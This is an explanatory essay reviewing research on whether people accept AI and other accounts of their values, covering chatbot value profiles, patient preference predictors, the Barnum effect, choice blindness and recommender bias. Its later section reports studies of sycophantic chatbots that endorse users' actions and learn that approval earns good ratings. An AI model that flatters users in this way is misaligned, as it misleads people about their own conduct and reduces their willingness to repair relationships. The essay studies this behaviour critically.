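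Such an experiment would have to be large. Akbulut and colleagues aimed for 380 people in each group to reliably detect an effect of *d* = 0.30. Detecting an effect half that size takes about four times as many people, or 1,520 per group, and the effect of knowledge alone may be even smaller.

The experiment should also include human advisers, some with a summary of the person's answers and some without. People might dislike any adviser they have just met, human or machine, having read about their private life. Without this comparison, researchers could conclude that people object to machines when they only want privacy.

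## Whether people accept a machine's account of their values and let it act on that account

In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, the chatbot did not show users the information it had about them. Other researchers have shown people a machine's description of their values and asked what they thought of it.

The user with the job offer might accept the chatbot's account that they value security. They might also follow its advice to turn the offer down. They would go further if they let the chatbot write to the startup and decline in their name. This is *delegation*, in which a machine acts on its judgment for someone instead of only advising them. A person who thinks the chatbot is right about security may still want to write that letter themselves.

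### A value profile from a month of chats

Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, asked 20 people to message "Day", a chatbot that acted as a friend, for about a month. Day ran on the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and its instructions did not mention values. Participants wrote about chores, video games, exams and family, and sent an average of 159 messages each. They also filled in a 57-item questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as tradition, achievement and humility. In a long interview afterwards, they saw what a language model had inferred from their messages.

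The model had answered the same 57 items on each participant's behalf, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). It gave the participant's own answer 30% of the time and came within one point of it 64% of the time. Two people picking numbers at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time, so the model's 64% was only 20 percentage points better than chance. The rank correlation between its value scores and the participants' own was about 0.58, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order.

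A machine can also come close to everybody's answers without telling one person from another. To check for this, Yun and colleagues calculated a statistic called weighted kappa for each value:

kappa = 1 − (average squared gap between the machine's and the person's answers) / (average squared gap with the answers paired at random)

A kappa of 0 means the model's answers fit the right person no better than a randomly chosen participant. On independence of thought, the model came within one point 75% of the time, one of its better results, yet kappa was 0.01. Probably almost everyone said they valued thinking for themselves, so predicting a high score for everyone would have been as accurate. Kappa was highest for humility, at 0.48, which means the squared gaps were about half as large as random pairing would produce. It was close to 0.1 for wealth, public image and the security of society.

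Yun and colleagues also tested whether the machine could answer questions on people's behalf. Participants read four unlabelled answers to each of five questions and rated how much each answer was like them, again from 1 to 6. Two of the questions, one about wealth and one about community, were the same for everyone. Each participant had written the other three, such as "What does love mean to you?" The table shows the average ratings.

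| What the model used to write the answer | Wealth | Community or individual freedom | Participants' own questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's chats | 4.80 | 4.95 | 4.83 |
| The person's 19 questionnaire scores | 4.85 | 4.50 | 4.62 |
| Random values | 3.55 | 3.35 | 3.70 |
| Values opposite to the person's | 2.85 | 3.10 | 2.27 |

Participants recognised themselves in the first two kinds of answer much more than in the others. But answers based on a month of conversation scored barely higher than answers based on 19 numbers from a questionnaire that takes about 20 minutes. Style may explain part of this small advantage, because the ratings did not separate an answer's content from its wording, and some participants noticed that the model had copied their favourite phrases. Answers based on random values still scored near the middle of the scale, which is consistent with people's general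 tendency to agree with pleasant, vague descriptions.

### What participants rejected

Participants also compared two unlabelled charts of their values, one based on their own questionnaire answers and one on the model's answers on their behalf. Fifteen of the 20 thought the chart from their own answers represented them better. Of the five who preferred the model's chart, one had misread some of the questions, and another thought that Koreans like her tend to choose the middle of a scale. The questionnaire is therefore an imperfect standard, and some of the model's apparent mistakes may have been mistakes participants made in answering it.

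Participants could then read the model's reasons for each answer. They often accepted the general idea but not how strongly the model had rated it. "It's a good try, but 6 is not the number I'd give," one said. Another participant enjoyed teasing the chatbot to see how it would react. The model classified this as a desire for power over people and scored him 5, where he had given himself 2.

Some participants objected to how the model used evidence. It cited a cheap kebab lunch as a sign that one participant did not care about being wealthy, which he called "super forced." Another participant had described herself as embarrassed to exist, and the model gave her a 6 for wanting to avoid being shamed by others. She had given herself a 3 because she did not much mind what other people thought. One man expected the model to infer from his comments about meditation that he cared for nature, but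 it gave him a 2, while he had given himself a 6.

The model also assumed that people didn't care about subjects they hadn't mentioned. One participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5, but he never raised the subject with Day, and the model rated it 2. After reading the model's explanation, he decided that it was right and that he just didn't think about the subject. He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up a value he held because the explanation was fluent.

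Across participants, the model tended to overestimate independence and underestimate tradition and power. Yun and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from its training data. The bias matters more than random errors because it pushes profiles in the same direction. It would make people with traditional values look more like everyone else, so their concern about uniqueness neglect would be partly justified.

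### What a sample of 20 can show

At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values, though some may have thought so at the start. Only seven agreed that AI can have values of its own. Yun and colleagues recruited the participants through personal and professional contacts, and all were in their twenties. Even in a random sample of 20, a result of 13 would be compatible with anything from about 41% to 85% of the population. The study therefore cannot show how many people would accept such a profile, or whether chats are a better basis for one than a questionnaire.

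The study is more useful as a record of the kinds of mistakes a model makes and how people respond to them. It also lacks a human comparison. A friend who had exchanged the same messages might have filled in the questionnaire no better, and participants might have found the friend's mistakes easier or harder to forgive.

Eighteen participants agreed that a map of topics drawn from their chats was accurate, yet 17 were worried about companies using the same methods to build profiles of people's values. The map's accuracy did not make participants comfortable with that use, and a company can exploit an accurate profile more than a poor one.

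### Three advisers and a birthday party

Park and colleagues studied people taking advice from a machine whose replies reflect their value scores. They showed 121 people in the US and UK eight dilemmas, each with replies from three chatbots that looked the same except for their names and colours. For each person, one bot always matched both the decision that the person's questionnaire scores favoured and the values behind it. Another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the values.

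In one dilemma, the user's best friend Maya is anxious about her 30th birthday party. The user is exhausted and has a major presentation at work on Monday. Someone whose scores put caring for friends above personal success would see these replies:

| What matches the person's scores | Recommendation | Reason given | Share of choices in all eight dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and values | Go to the party | Maya has always supported you and needs you beside her | 31% |
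| Decision only | Go to the party | Keeping your commitments under pressure builds your reputation | 29% |
| Values only | Stay home and work | You are too drained to be good company, and can give Maya real attention later | 40% |

When participants chose which bot they would want to ask about a similar decision, they most often picked the one that argued from their own values for the option they had not chosen. It led the bot that matched both their values and their decision by about 8 percentage points, and the bot that matched only their decision by about 10. Both leads are too large for chance to explain easily.

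Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative when it comes with reasons they already care about. This would be an encouraging result, since it would mean that a machine need not agree with its users to keep them. But the design allows a simpler explanation. Two of the three bots always recommended the option that the scores favoured, so anyone who leaned that way had two bots to choose from, while anyone who leaned the other way had only one. Suppose people simply picked a bot that recommended what they already wanted to do, and did not care about its reasons. If they wanted the favoured option 60% of the time, the shares would be:

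bots recommending the favoured option = 60% / 2 = 30% each

bot recommending the other option = 40%

These figures almost exactly match the observed ones. The assumption is plausible, because the researchers did not ask participants what they would do, and a general value score predicts a particular decision poorly. Only the first two bots recommended the same thing for different reasons, and participants chose them about equally often. The difference may have been too subtle, since people who checked the materials beforehand had some difficulty telling such reasons apart. Still, the experiment provides no clear evidence that people care whether a machine argues from their values. Park and colleagues could have tested this by adding a fourth bot that gave a reply they had already written, which recommended the other option based on the other value.

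The participants' explanations also suggest that the scores were a poor guide to what felt right. Of 95 people who explained which bot they liked best overall, 31 said it matched their thinking, values or choices. But according to their scores, 22 of those 31 had chosen a bot that did not match them in one respect.

The kind of dilemma may also have mattered. About 88% of participants put caring values above success and power. In half of the dilemmas, the bot that argued only from their values therefore tended to recommend the more self-interested option for unselfish reasons. For example, it told people to take a well-paid job at a questionable company because they could push for better conduct from the inside. Its lead was larger in these dilemmas than in the others. Participants may have wanted another perspective, or they may have liked having a respectable reason for choosing the option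 that benefited them.

### From asking for advice to letting it act

Park and colleagues then asked participants how they would use the same three bots in new situations. For six of these, such as apologising to a friend, giving $1,000 to charity or choosing which job candidates should advance, participants said which bot, if any, they would consult and which they would let act for them. Participants also read messages from five friends asking for advice, and could either write the reply themselves or let a bot draft it. They did not see what the bots would say or do.

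Participants refused all three bots in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% of choices about drafting and 38% of choices about acting. The consulting and acting choices concerned the same six situations, so the 26-point difference between them is good evidence that people treat permission to act as a separate matter from advice. The drafting figure is harder to compare because it comes from different situations.

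Closer agreement with a person's values did not overcome this reluctance. Among people who would let some bot act, none of the three was clearly more popular. The bot that matched only a person's values had led earlier, but it lost that lead once participants had to choose without seeing its replies. People who ranked one value far above another were more cautious about some kinds of help. The third of participants with the strongest priorities rejected a draft in 41% of their choices, compared with 16% for the third with the weakest. These people may have felt that they already knew what to say, or may have had more to lose from a message that misrepresented them.

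Participants were about as reluctant to let a bot act in personal matters (37%) as in decisions that affected other people (40%). This is surprising, because some personal acts seem to lose their point when somebody else performs them. If a machine writes and sends an apology, the friend who receives it may doubt that the sender is sorry, however well the machine understood the sender's values. Many people would not let another person send their apology either. Park and colleagues did not offer a human delegate, so we cannot tell how much of the reluctance was about machines.

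People still allowed a bot to act in 62% of choices, after seeing it answer only eight dilemmas. Hardly anyone in Bigman and Gray's surgery experiment wanted the computer to decide. Much of the difference is probably because the later study had lower stakes and its bots sent no real messages and spent no real money. People who let a bot act in a survey may hesitate to let it message a real friend.

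### Predicting what a patient would have wanted

Unlike people who delegate an apology, some patients cannot later object to what was done on their behalf. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* begins with the case of S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and whose brain went without oxygen. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial feeding. She had left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about whether she would have wanted to continue.

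In such cases, doctors usually ask a relative or another *surrogate* to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* (Howard, Rivlin and colleagues, 2022) reports that surrogates correctly predict whether a patient would accept a treatment in only 54% to 68% of hypothetical cases, where guessing would be right half the time. Talking about the patient's wishes in advance has not improved their predictions. The task also distresses them, and in one study about a third of surrogates for patients in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress.

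The idea of using statistics instead goes back to 2007, when *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* outlined an indicator based on the preferences of the US public. It did not account for a patient's religion, age or gender. In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller *patient preference predictor*. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, their values and the treatments they would want. A model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would probably choose.

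A newer proposal is to train a language model further on the patient's own emails, social media posts, medical records or interviews. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, call the result a "digital psychological twin". They have not yet finished and tested a prototype. Starke and colleagues used other machine-learning methods to build a related system, which predicted preferences correctly up to 70.6% of the time. That is slightly above the usual range for surrogates, but the surrogate figures come from other studies with different patients and questions, so they are not evidence that the machine would predict a particular patient's preferences better than her husband would.

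Evidence from outside medicine is more impressive. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and used the interviews to build simulations of them. The simulations matched people's answers to a general social survey about 85% as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. But people are better prepared for a survey about political and social attitudes, on which they have often expressed opinions, than for a question about life support, which they may never have considered.

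### Whether relatives, patients and doctors would accept a prediction

Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 surrogates, people who had recently made medical decisions for an incapacitated adult. If a predictor made surrogates more accurate, 10 would strongly support using one, 11 would moderately support it and 5 would not support it. Some supporters thought it would help other people but not themselves, because they already knew what the patient wanted. They may be wrong, since even surrogates who have known a patient for decades often mispredict what the patient wants. Other supporters expected a prediction to be a useful starting point, or a comfort to someone making the decision alone.

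Twenty-four of the 26 said that the surrogate should decide whether and how to use the tool, so supporting it did not mean letting it make the decision. Five feared that hospitals might use it to deny patients expensive care, and one feared that it might be biased against minorities. Two of those who opposed the tool thought that surrogates should choose what is medically best, not what the patient would have chosen, so a more accurate prediction of the patient's choice would not change their minds.

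An earlier survey that Howard and colleagues cite found that most patients also supported a predictor if it improved accuracy. Most patients prefer the method that best predicts their wishes to the one that spares their family the most stress. They might therefore want doctors to use an accurate predictor even when the surrogate objects, which the surrogates in the interviews would not allow.

Doctors have been more hesitant. In *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, German anaesthesiologists and internists considered an imagined hospital program that predicts patients' preferences from medical records. Earp and colleagues report that these doctors worried about unexplained predictions and less individual care, though they thought the program might make decisions more objective and save time.

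Two surveys from 2026 asked about medical AI in general. In *Current patient attitudes to artificial intelligence applications in radiology*, 77% of people wanted to know if AI predicted that they would develop a disease, but only 23% trusted a computer to make medical decisions, while 50% did not. In *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, members of hospital advisory councils for patients and families rated their agreement with statements from 1 to 5. The average was 4.29 for AI having a role in healthcare and 1.38 for letting it make treatment decisions on its own. Only about 20 members took part, most of them white and highly educated, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

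All these people judged tools that hardly exist, so they could assume a predictor would be accurate without having seen its predictions conflict with their own judgment about someone they loved. Earp and colleagues say they will report in later work how accurate a predictor would have to be before patients and relatives were willing to use it.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a decision about a patient should reflect that patient's own values. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) describes the failure to do this as a key weakness of predictions from age, race or income, even when they are correct. The objection resembles uniqueness neglect but does not depend on the machine being wrong. The personalised version is a reply to this objection. If S had once written to a friend that she would never want to live without being able to communicate, a prediction that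 drew on that message would at least reflect something she had said.

Personal data may not be enough, however. Starke and Jox argue that a language model could fall back on the views most common in its original training data and miss a patient who thinks differently. Earp and colleagues answer that developers can adjust how strongly the patient's own data affect the model, and that only experiments can show how well this works. This is fair, but the errors in the study by Yun and colleagues suggest that the risk is real, and good average accuracy could hide it.

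Critics also doubt that people's writing shows what they value. Social media users often present the life they want others to see, and few posts or emails concern medical treatment. Earp and colleagues reply that people present themselves favourably in conversations with doctors too, and that patients could choose in advance which data to include. They would let a surrogate give permission to use the data if the patient had not. A patient might reasonably object more to a relative handing over years of private messages than to the prediction itself.

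No one can fully check a prediction about S. If she dies, nobody can ask her, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues therefore propose testing predictors on people who can still answer, by comparing the predictions with what those people say they would want in imagined situations. The same test would show how well their relatives predict those answers. It is probably the best test available, although it measures what healthy people expect to want when they are ill.

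The test would be less useful for what Earp and colleagues think a predictor should ultimately do. Suppose a patient has always refused drugs through a drip, but only because of a terror of needles. A model that predicts choices should forecast another refusal. Earp and colleagues want the predictor to identify the treatment that fits the patient's deeper values, which may mean giving the drip. Many patients would be grateful for this, but it requires judging which of their choices express their real values. That is like telling someone "you value security more than you admit", except that the patient can no longer deny it. People's answers to imagined cases cannot settle whether the judgment is right.

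### Who has the last word

Earp and colleagues would make the predictor optional and leave people responsible for the final decision. Some critics think this underestimates the predictor's influence. A relative who disagrees with a precise-looking answer may feel obliged to prove it wrong, and an exhausted family may find it easier to accept it. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives already have to justify themselves when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflicting prediction might reveal that a relative is following their own wishes instead of the patient's. But having the final say does not guarantee independent judgment, since participants in the experiments by Landes and colleagues were also free to ignore the assistant's advice and were still influenced by it.

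Howard and colleagues suggest a compromise in which doctors follow the prediction unless the surrogate objects. The surrogate would formally remain in charge, but the machine would decide whenever the surrogate was too unsure or tired to object. Relatives who are confident they know the patient would overrule it most often, but their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

The right to overrule a machine can make decisions better or worse. Suppose a predictor is right about 70 of 100 patients who face a choice between two treatments. If relatives overrule 10 of the 30 wrong predictions and 7 of the 70 right ones, the number of patients who receive what they would have chosen is:

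70 + 10 − 7 = 73

If the relatives overrule 14 of the right predictions instead of 7, the result is:

70 + 10 − 14 = 66

Four patients would then not get the treatment they wanted if relatives stayed in charge. Some families and patients might accept that, because they care about who makes the decision as well as the result. Most patients want their loved ones to decide for them, even though loved ones often predict their wishes wrongly. Greater accuracy weakens the practical case for letting relatives overrule a machine, but it does not show that the machine is entitled to decide.

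Patients could settle part of this in advance. The bioethicists Ballantyne and Style suggest using a predictor to fill in a person's treatment instructions while that person can still read and correct them. S could have deleted anything that sounded wrong and stated whether the prediction should bind her family or only inform them. Her corrections might have been mistaken, but she would have approved the document. Without her approval, her husband and parents could agree that a prediction was probably accurate and still disagree about whether to follow it.

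## Whether agreement shows that the judgment is right

If S had approved a prediction of her treatment wishes while she was well, her approval would not have proved it true. Designers of chatbots and recommender systems have the same problem when they ask users to confirm a guess. A chatbot might tell the user with the job offer, "You value security more than you admit." If the user replies, "Yes, that's me," the chatbot may store the claim as confirmed.

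That reply is evidence only if people are less likely to agree with such a claim when it is false. Suppose half of a system's claims are true, and users accept 90% of the true ones and 70% of the false ones. Then:

share of accepted claims that are true = (0.5 × 90%) / (0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70%) ≈ 56%

The designer could have expected 50% of the claims to be true before asking anyone, so the users' agreement adds very little. If users accepted only 10% of the false claims, 90% of the claims they accepted would be true. A high rate of agreement is therefore weak evidence that the claims are true until someone has measured how often people accept false ones.

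### Descriptions that fit almost everyone

The psychologist Bertram Forer tested this on his introductory class in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students a questionnaire about matters such as hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. The sketches were identical and contained 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book sold at a newsstand.

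The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their personality. The average was 4.3, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. They also marked each of the 13 statements as true of themselves, false or uncertain, and on average accepted 10.2. The table shows their answers to four of the statements.

| Statement | True | False | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| You tend to be critical of yourself | 38 | 0 | 1 |
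| Security is one of your major goals | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| You have had problems with sexual adjustment | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| Some of your aspirations are unrealistic | 12 | 9 | 18 |

The students may have been right to accept these statements, since most people do criticise themselves. Their mistake was to treat the sketch as evidence that the questionnaire worked. All but one rated the questionnaire 4 or 5 as a way of revealing personality, although their answers had not affected the sketch. Even the student who accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2 gave the questionnaire a 4.

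A chatbot could gain credibility in the same way. If it told every user that security mattered to them, most would probably agree, and the designer might conclude that it had learned to identify people's values. Forer argued that confirmation is meaningful only when a method makes different predictions for different people and each prediction fits the person it was made for. He also found that students judged single statements more critically than the whole sketch, so a designer learns less from a user who approves an entire profile than from one who checks each line.

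The University of Western Ontario's *The Barnum Effect* reports that later researchers repeated the demonstration in the 1970s and 1980s and found an average rating of 4.2. Psychologists also call the Barnum effect the Forer effect. Forer's original class had no comparison group that received genuine descriptions, so his demonstration showed that people accept generic accounts, but not whether they would have preferred accurate ones.

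### Invented predictions from an AI

An AI label can also make an invented prediction convincing. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, had 238 people complete fictitious assessments of their personality and star sign and play a simulated investment game. Participants then read predictions about their future as investors, supposedly from AI, astrology and personality psychology. The researchers had made up all the predictions and randomly assigned each participant favourable or unfavourable ones.

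Participants rated how valid the predictions were on a seven-point scale. In the researchers' statistical model, favourable AI predictions scored 5.10 among women with a bachelor's degree, the model's baseline group. Astrology scored 0.66 points lower, while personality psychology scored about the same as AI. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, with no clear difference between sources. An unfavourable AI prediction would therefore score about 3.9, just below the middle of the scale.

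Whether a prediction was favourable mattered more than whether it came from AI or astrology. People who believed the astrological predictions also tended to believe the AI ones, and more analytical thinkers were not clearly more sceptical. Participants rated the predictions as slightly more personal than valid, although the predictions were assigned at random.

The experiment had the same gap as Forer's. Nobody received a prediction really based on their own behaviour, so Lee and colleagues could not test whether people would have found one more convincing. Participants who knew they were careful with money may also have been sensible to doubt the unfavourable predictions. But a designer who saw only the ratings might have concluded that the AI understood its users fairly well.

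### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also accept a false account of something they did a moment ago. In experiments on *choice blindness*, a participant chooses between two options, and the researcher secretly swaps them before asking about the choice. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes earlier studies in which people often missed the swap and made up reasons for choosing the option they had turned down. Some studies also found that, immediately afterwards, people liked that option more.

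How often people notice that their choice has been swapped depends on the task. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people chose between pairs of faces, and the researchers swapped three of the 15 choices in each set. Participants noticed 34% of the swaps when the faces were neutral and 18% when they were sad.

*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* describes an experiment that is closer to what happens when a system shows users a record of their preferences. After 88 participants rated how sympathetic other people seemed, the researchers altered three of each participant's ratings. Participants noticed 107 of the 264 changes, or 41%. They did hardly any better when the change moved a rating from one half of the scale to the other, as from "sympathetic" to "not sympathetic". They improved with practice, noticing 35% of the first changes and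 47% of the third.

In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, personal relevance made little difference to whether 87 adolescents noticed that their choices had been swapped. At the time, they noticed about 11% of swaps when the choice was highly relevant to them and about 10% when it was not. When the researchers asked afterwards, the figures rose to 58% and 55%. The rise may have occurred because some adolescents had noticed immediately but were too polite or unsure to object, or because the question suggested that something had been wrong and led some to claim they had noticed.

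A user who does not correct a chatbot's summary may agree with it, may not have read it closely, or may not think it worth disputing. People have usually thought about their own careers for much longer than about a stranger's face, so they should catch more errors about what they want from a job. But a profile often summarises answers that the user gave months earlier and no longer remembers, which makes errors harder to catch.

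### How a prediction can confirm itself

Once a user accepts a false account, the system may use that acceptance as data. Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003), in *Is seeing believing?*, studied this with film ratings. Users were fairly consistent when they re-rated films without help. When the system showed its prediction as they rated, their ratings moved towards it, whether or not it was accurate.

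Companies judge a recommender system by comparing its predictions with users' ratings. If seeing a prediction pulls a user's rating toward it, the system will look more accurate than it is. The system then uses the distorted rating to infer what this user and similar users like.

Faded memory might explain the result, because someone who saw a film years ago may need a hint to rate it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues therefore collected ratings immediately after people had watched a television programme or read a joke (*Understanding the Implications of Recommender Systems on Our Views and Behaviors*). In the joke experiment, they raised or lowered the system's real predictions by up to 1.5 points, and each point of change moved people's ratings by an average of 0.35 points in the same direction.

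Suppose a user's own liking for a joke is 3 out of 5, but the system mistakenly predicts 4. If honest mistakes have the same effect as deliberate ones, the user's rating will be:

rating = 3 + 0.35 × (4 − 3) = 3.35

The system was wrong by 1 point, but it recorded an error of only 0.65. If it lowered its prediction to 3.35 and asked for another rating, the same formula would give about 3.12, which is closer to the truth. But people seldom rate the same joke or film repeatedly, so the first distorted rating may be the only one the system gets.

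The effect has limits. In one of the television experiments, an accurate prediction did not change people's ratings. In another, false predictions had no clear effect when participants had reason to think the system unreliable. Cosley and colleagues also found that users could detect a system that manipulated its predictions. People are therefore least likely to correct a system when they trust it and it is wrong by a plausible amount.

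Removing the distortion afterwards is difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* found that adjusting the ratings with an algorithm worked poorly, probably because predictions affect different users and items differently. Preventing the bias when collecting the ratings worked better. A chatbot could do this by asking users how important security is to them before revealing what it has inferred.

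That precaution matters more for values than for jokes. If a chatbot tells someone that they value security, and this leads them to care more about it, the claim has become true. The designer will find it hard to tell this change from an accurate inference.

### Chatbots that agree with their users

The chatbot's claims may also be ones the user already wants to hear. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. On average, the models endorsed people's actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that all of these posters were, but the models endorsed what the poster had done in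 51% of cases.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how such replies affect people. In two, participants imagined being someone the forum had judged to be wrong in a conflict, and read a reply that approved or disapproved of that person's behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after an approving reply than after a disapproving one.

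| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with an AI or human label | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Their own conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Approval also affected the messages people wrote to the other person in the conflict. Of the participants who had received disapproving replies, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

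Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the approving replies 9–15% higher. They trusted the approving chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They often called it "objective", "fair" or "honest", although it had only repeated their own side of the story. In the experiment that varied the label, people rated the reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not clearly change how much the reply influenced their judgment. The adviser had a stronger effect on people who saw it as more objective.

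These ratings mislead designers in a predictable direction. Cheng and colleagues point out that companies train models to satisfy users immediately, so a model can learn that expressing approval of users earns good ratings. If a company trained a model on whether users accepted its claims about their values, the model could improve its score by making more agreeable claims, without learning anything about the users.

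The experiments compared approving replies with disapproving ones, so they do not show exactly how much harm the approval did. Perhaps the disapproving replies made people doubt themselves as much as the approving ones reassured them. In the imagined conflicts, self-doubt was appropriate given the forum's verdict. But in the third experiment, nobody outside the conversation had judged the participants' own conflicts, and some participants may have been in the right.

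Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared an agreeable chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeable chatbot led people to blame the other person no more, and consider that person's perspective no less, than a neutral conversation did. This suggests that disapproving replies account for some of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. But the two teams asked different questions, and a person can feel more in the right without blaming anyone else more. Cheng and colleagues also found it hard to write neutral replies, because people often took them as approval.

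People preferred agreement in the newer work too. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. When asked which one they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% picked the agreeable one. They were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

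Feeling understood by a chatbot was a poor sign that it knew anything about the user. In a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, those given a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in up to 12 conversations. The researchers erased the chatbot's memory after each conversation, yet people felt slightly more understood as the weeks passed, and the increase was steeper with the agreeable version. By the end, users of that version felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives than users of the neutral version (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7).

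### What people reject and what they learn

People in these experiments did not accept everything they were told. Seven of Forer's 39 students denied that security was one of their major goals. Participants in the study by Yun and colleagues tended not to recognise themselves in answers based on values opposite to their own. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, absurd reasons seemed to push people away from a recommendation. People seem to be fairly good at rejecting accounts that are plainly wrong, but much worse at rejecting those that are vague, flattering or only slightly wrong.

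A refusal can also be mistaken. If people believe good news about themselves more readily than bad news, they will sometimes reject an unwelcome truth. People are also imperfect judges of themselves. The participants who explained choices they had never made were presumably sincere, and most of the people ChatGPT influenced in the study by Krügel and colleagues said it had not affected them.

People can also misremember in ways that protect their self-image. Three weeks after telling his students about the trick, Forer pretended to have lost track of whose ratings were whose and asked 32 of them to recall what they had given the sketch. Eight remembered a lower rating than they had given, and nobody remembered a higher one.

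An outside view can therefore teach people something true. A man who thinks of himself as adventurous may learn from a chatbot that he has mentioned his pension in every conversation about work, and realise that he has been avoiding risk for years. If he first denies that he avoids risk and later agrees, he may have discovered something about himself, or he may have come to believe the claim because a machine he likes kept repeating it.

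The man's reasons may help to tell these apart, but only if somebody can check them, because people in choice blindness experiments also gave reasons for choices they had not made. "I like to feel safe" would fit almost anybody, whereas "I turned down the Lisbon job because the contract was only for a year" refers to an event that the man's emails or his sister could confirm. But one event is weak evidence, since a person who searches their past for examples of caution will usually find some.

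### What could count as the right answer

If the user's agreement is not enough, a designer needs another standard for deciding whether a claim was right.

The user's later choices have the advantage that other people can observe them. If the user turns down the startup and then two more risky jobs, the claim about security looks more plausible. But the inversion problem remains, because other motives could produce the same choices. The claim may also have caused the choices. A user who has accepted that they love security has a new reason to refuse the next startup, and the system will then count its prediction as correct.

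Designers could instead ask whether the person still accepts the claim after thinking about it for a month. For values, this is probably the best single standard, because a person's values are what they hold to be important. A delay also removes some of the answers that people gave out of politeness or momentary pleasure. But a belief can also be stable because the person has heard it repeatedly. In the three-week trial, people felt increasingly understood by the chatbot, although its knowledge of them did not grow. Someone who reflects on a claim mainly by discussing it with the chatbot that made it has not really gotten a second opinion. It is also unclear when reflection should end, since a person might value security at 30 and regret that choice at 50.

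Friends and relatives can notice habits that the user overlooks, and they have less need to protect the user's self-image. But each sees only part of the user's life. A colleague may know the user as someone who checks every budget twice, while a sister knows the same person as a climber. Even close relatives often wrongly predict which medical treatment someone would accept. Forer's criticism also applies to friends and relatives, because a friend would confirm that the user is sometimes self-critical just as readily as the user would. Friends are more useful when they have to choose which of several accounts describes the user.

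Well-being is a better test of claims about a person's interests than of claims about their values. If the chatbot says that staying in the steady job would be good for the user, the user's health and happiness a year later are relevant. But nobody can observe how the same person would have felt at the startup. Researchers can compare large groups instead. Luettgau and colleagues did this and found that people who received personal advice were no happier after a few weeks than people who talked about hobbies. That comparison gives little information about any one user, and it cannot establish what the user values.

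Because these standards fail for different reasons, a claim that meets several of them is more credible than a claim that meets only one. The chatbot's claim that security matters to the user would have good support if the user had ranked security first on a questionnaire, two friends had independently said the same, and the user had given up money for a permanent contract. This support holds only if all the evidence dates from before the chatbot made its claim, because the claim could have influenced any later evidence.

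### A test with true, false and flattering accounts

Researchers could use such evidence to measure whether people can tell accurate accounts of themselves from inaccurate ones. Participants would complete a values questionnaire twice, a month apart. Two people who know each participant well would answer it on the participant's behalf, and the researchers would collect examples of the participant's past decisions. They would keep only the claims that all this evidence supported.

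Each participant would then read a mixture of accounts in random order. Truth and flattery should vary separately, because otherwise nobody could tell which of them people were responding to. For a participant who clearly puts security above adventure, the claims might be:

| | Flattering | Unflattering |
|---|---|---|
| True | You plan ahead so that nobody who depends on you has to worry | You miss opportunities because you fear losing what you have |
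| False | You have the courage to give up comfort for a new idea | You take risks with money that your family needs |

The mixture should also include a generic account like Forer's and an account the researchers wrote for a different participant. The flattery could vary in degree, as in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), where people read AI replies to conflicts at five levels of validation. Half the participants would believe that an AI wrote the accounts, and half that a human counsellor did. All of them should know beforehand that some accounts are wrong, but not how many. This warning would make them more suspicious than ordinary users, so the test would probably overestimate how well people detect errors in daily life.

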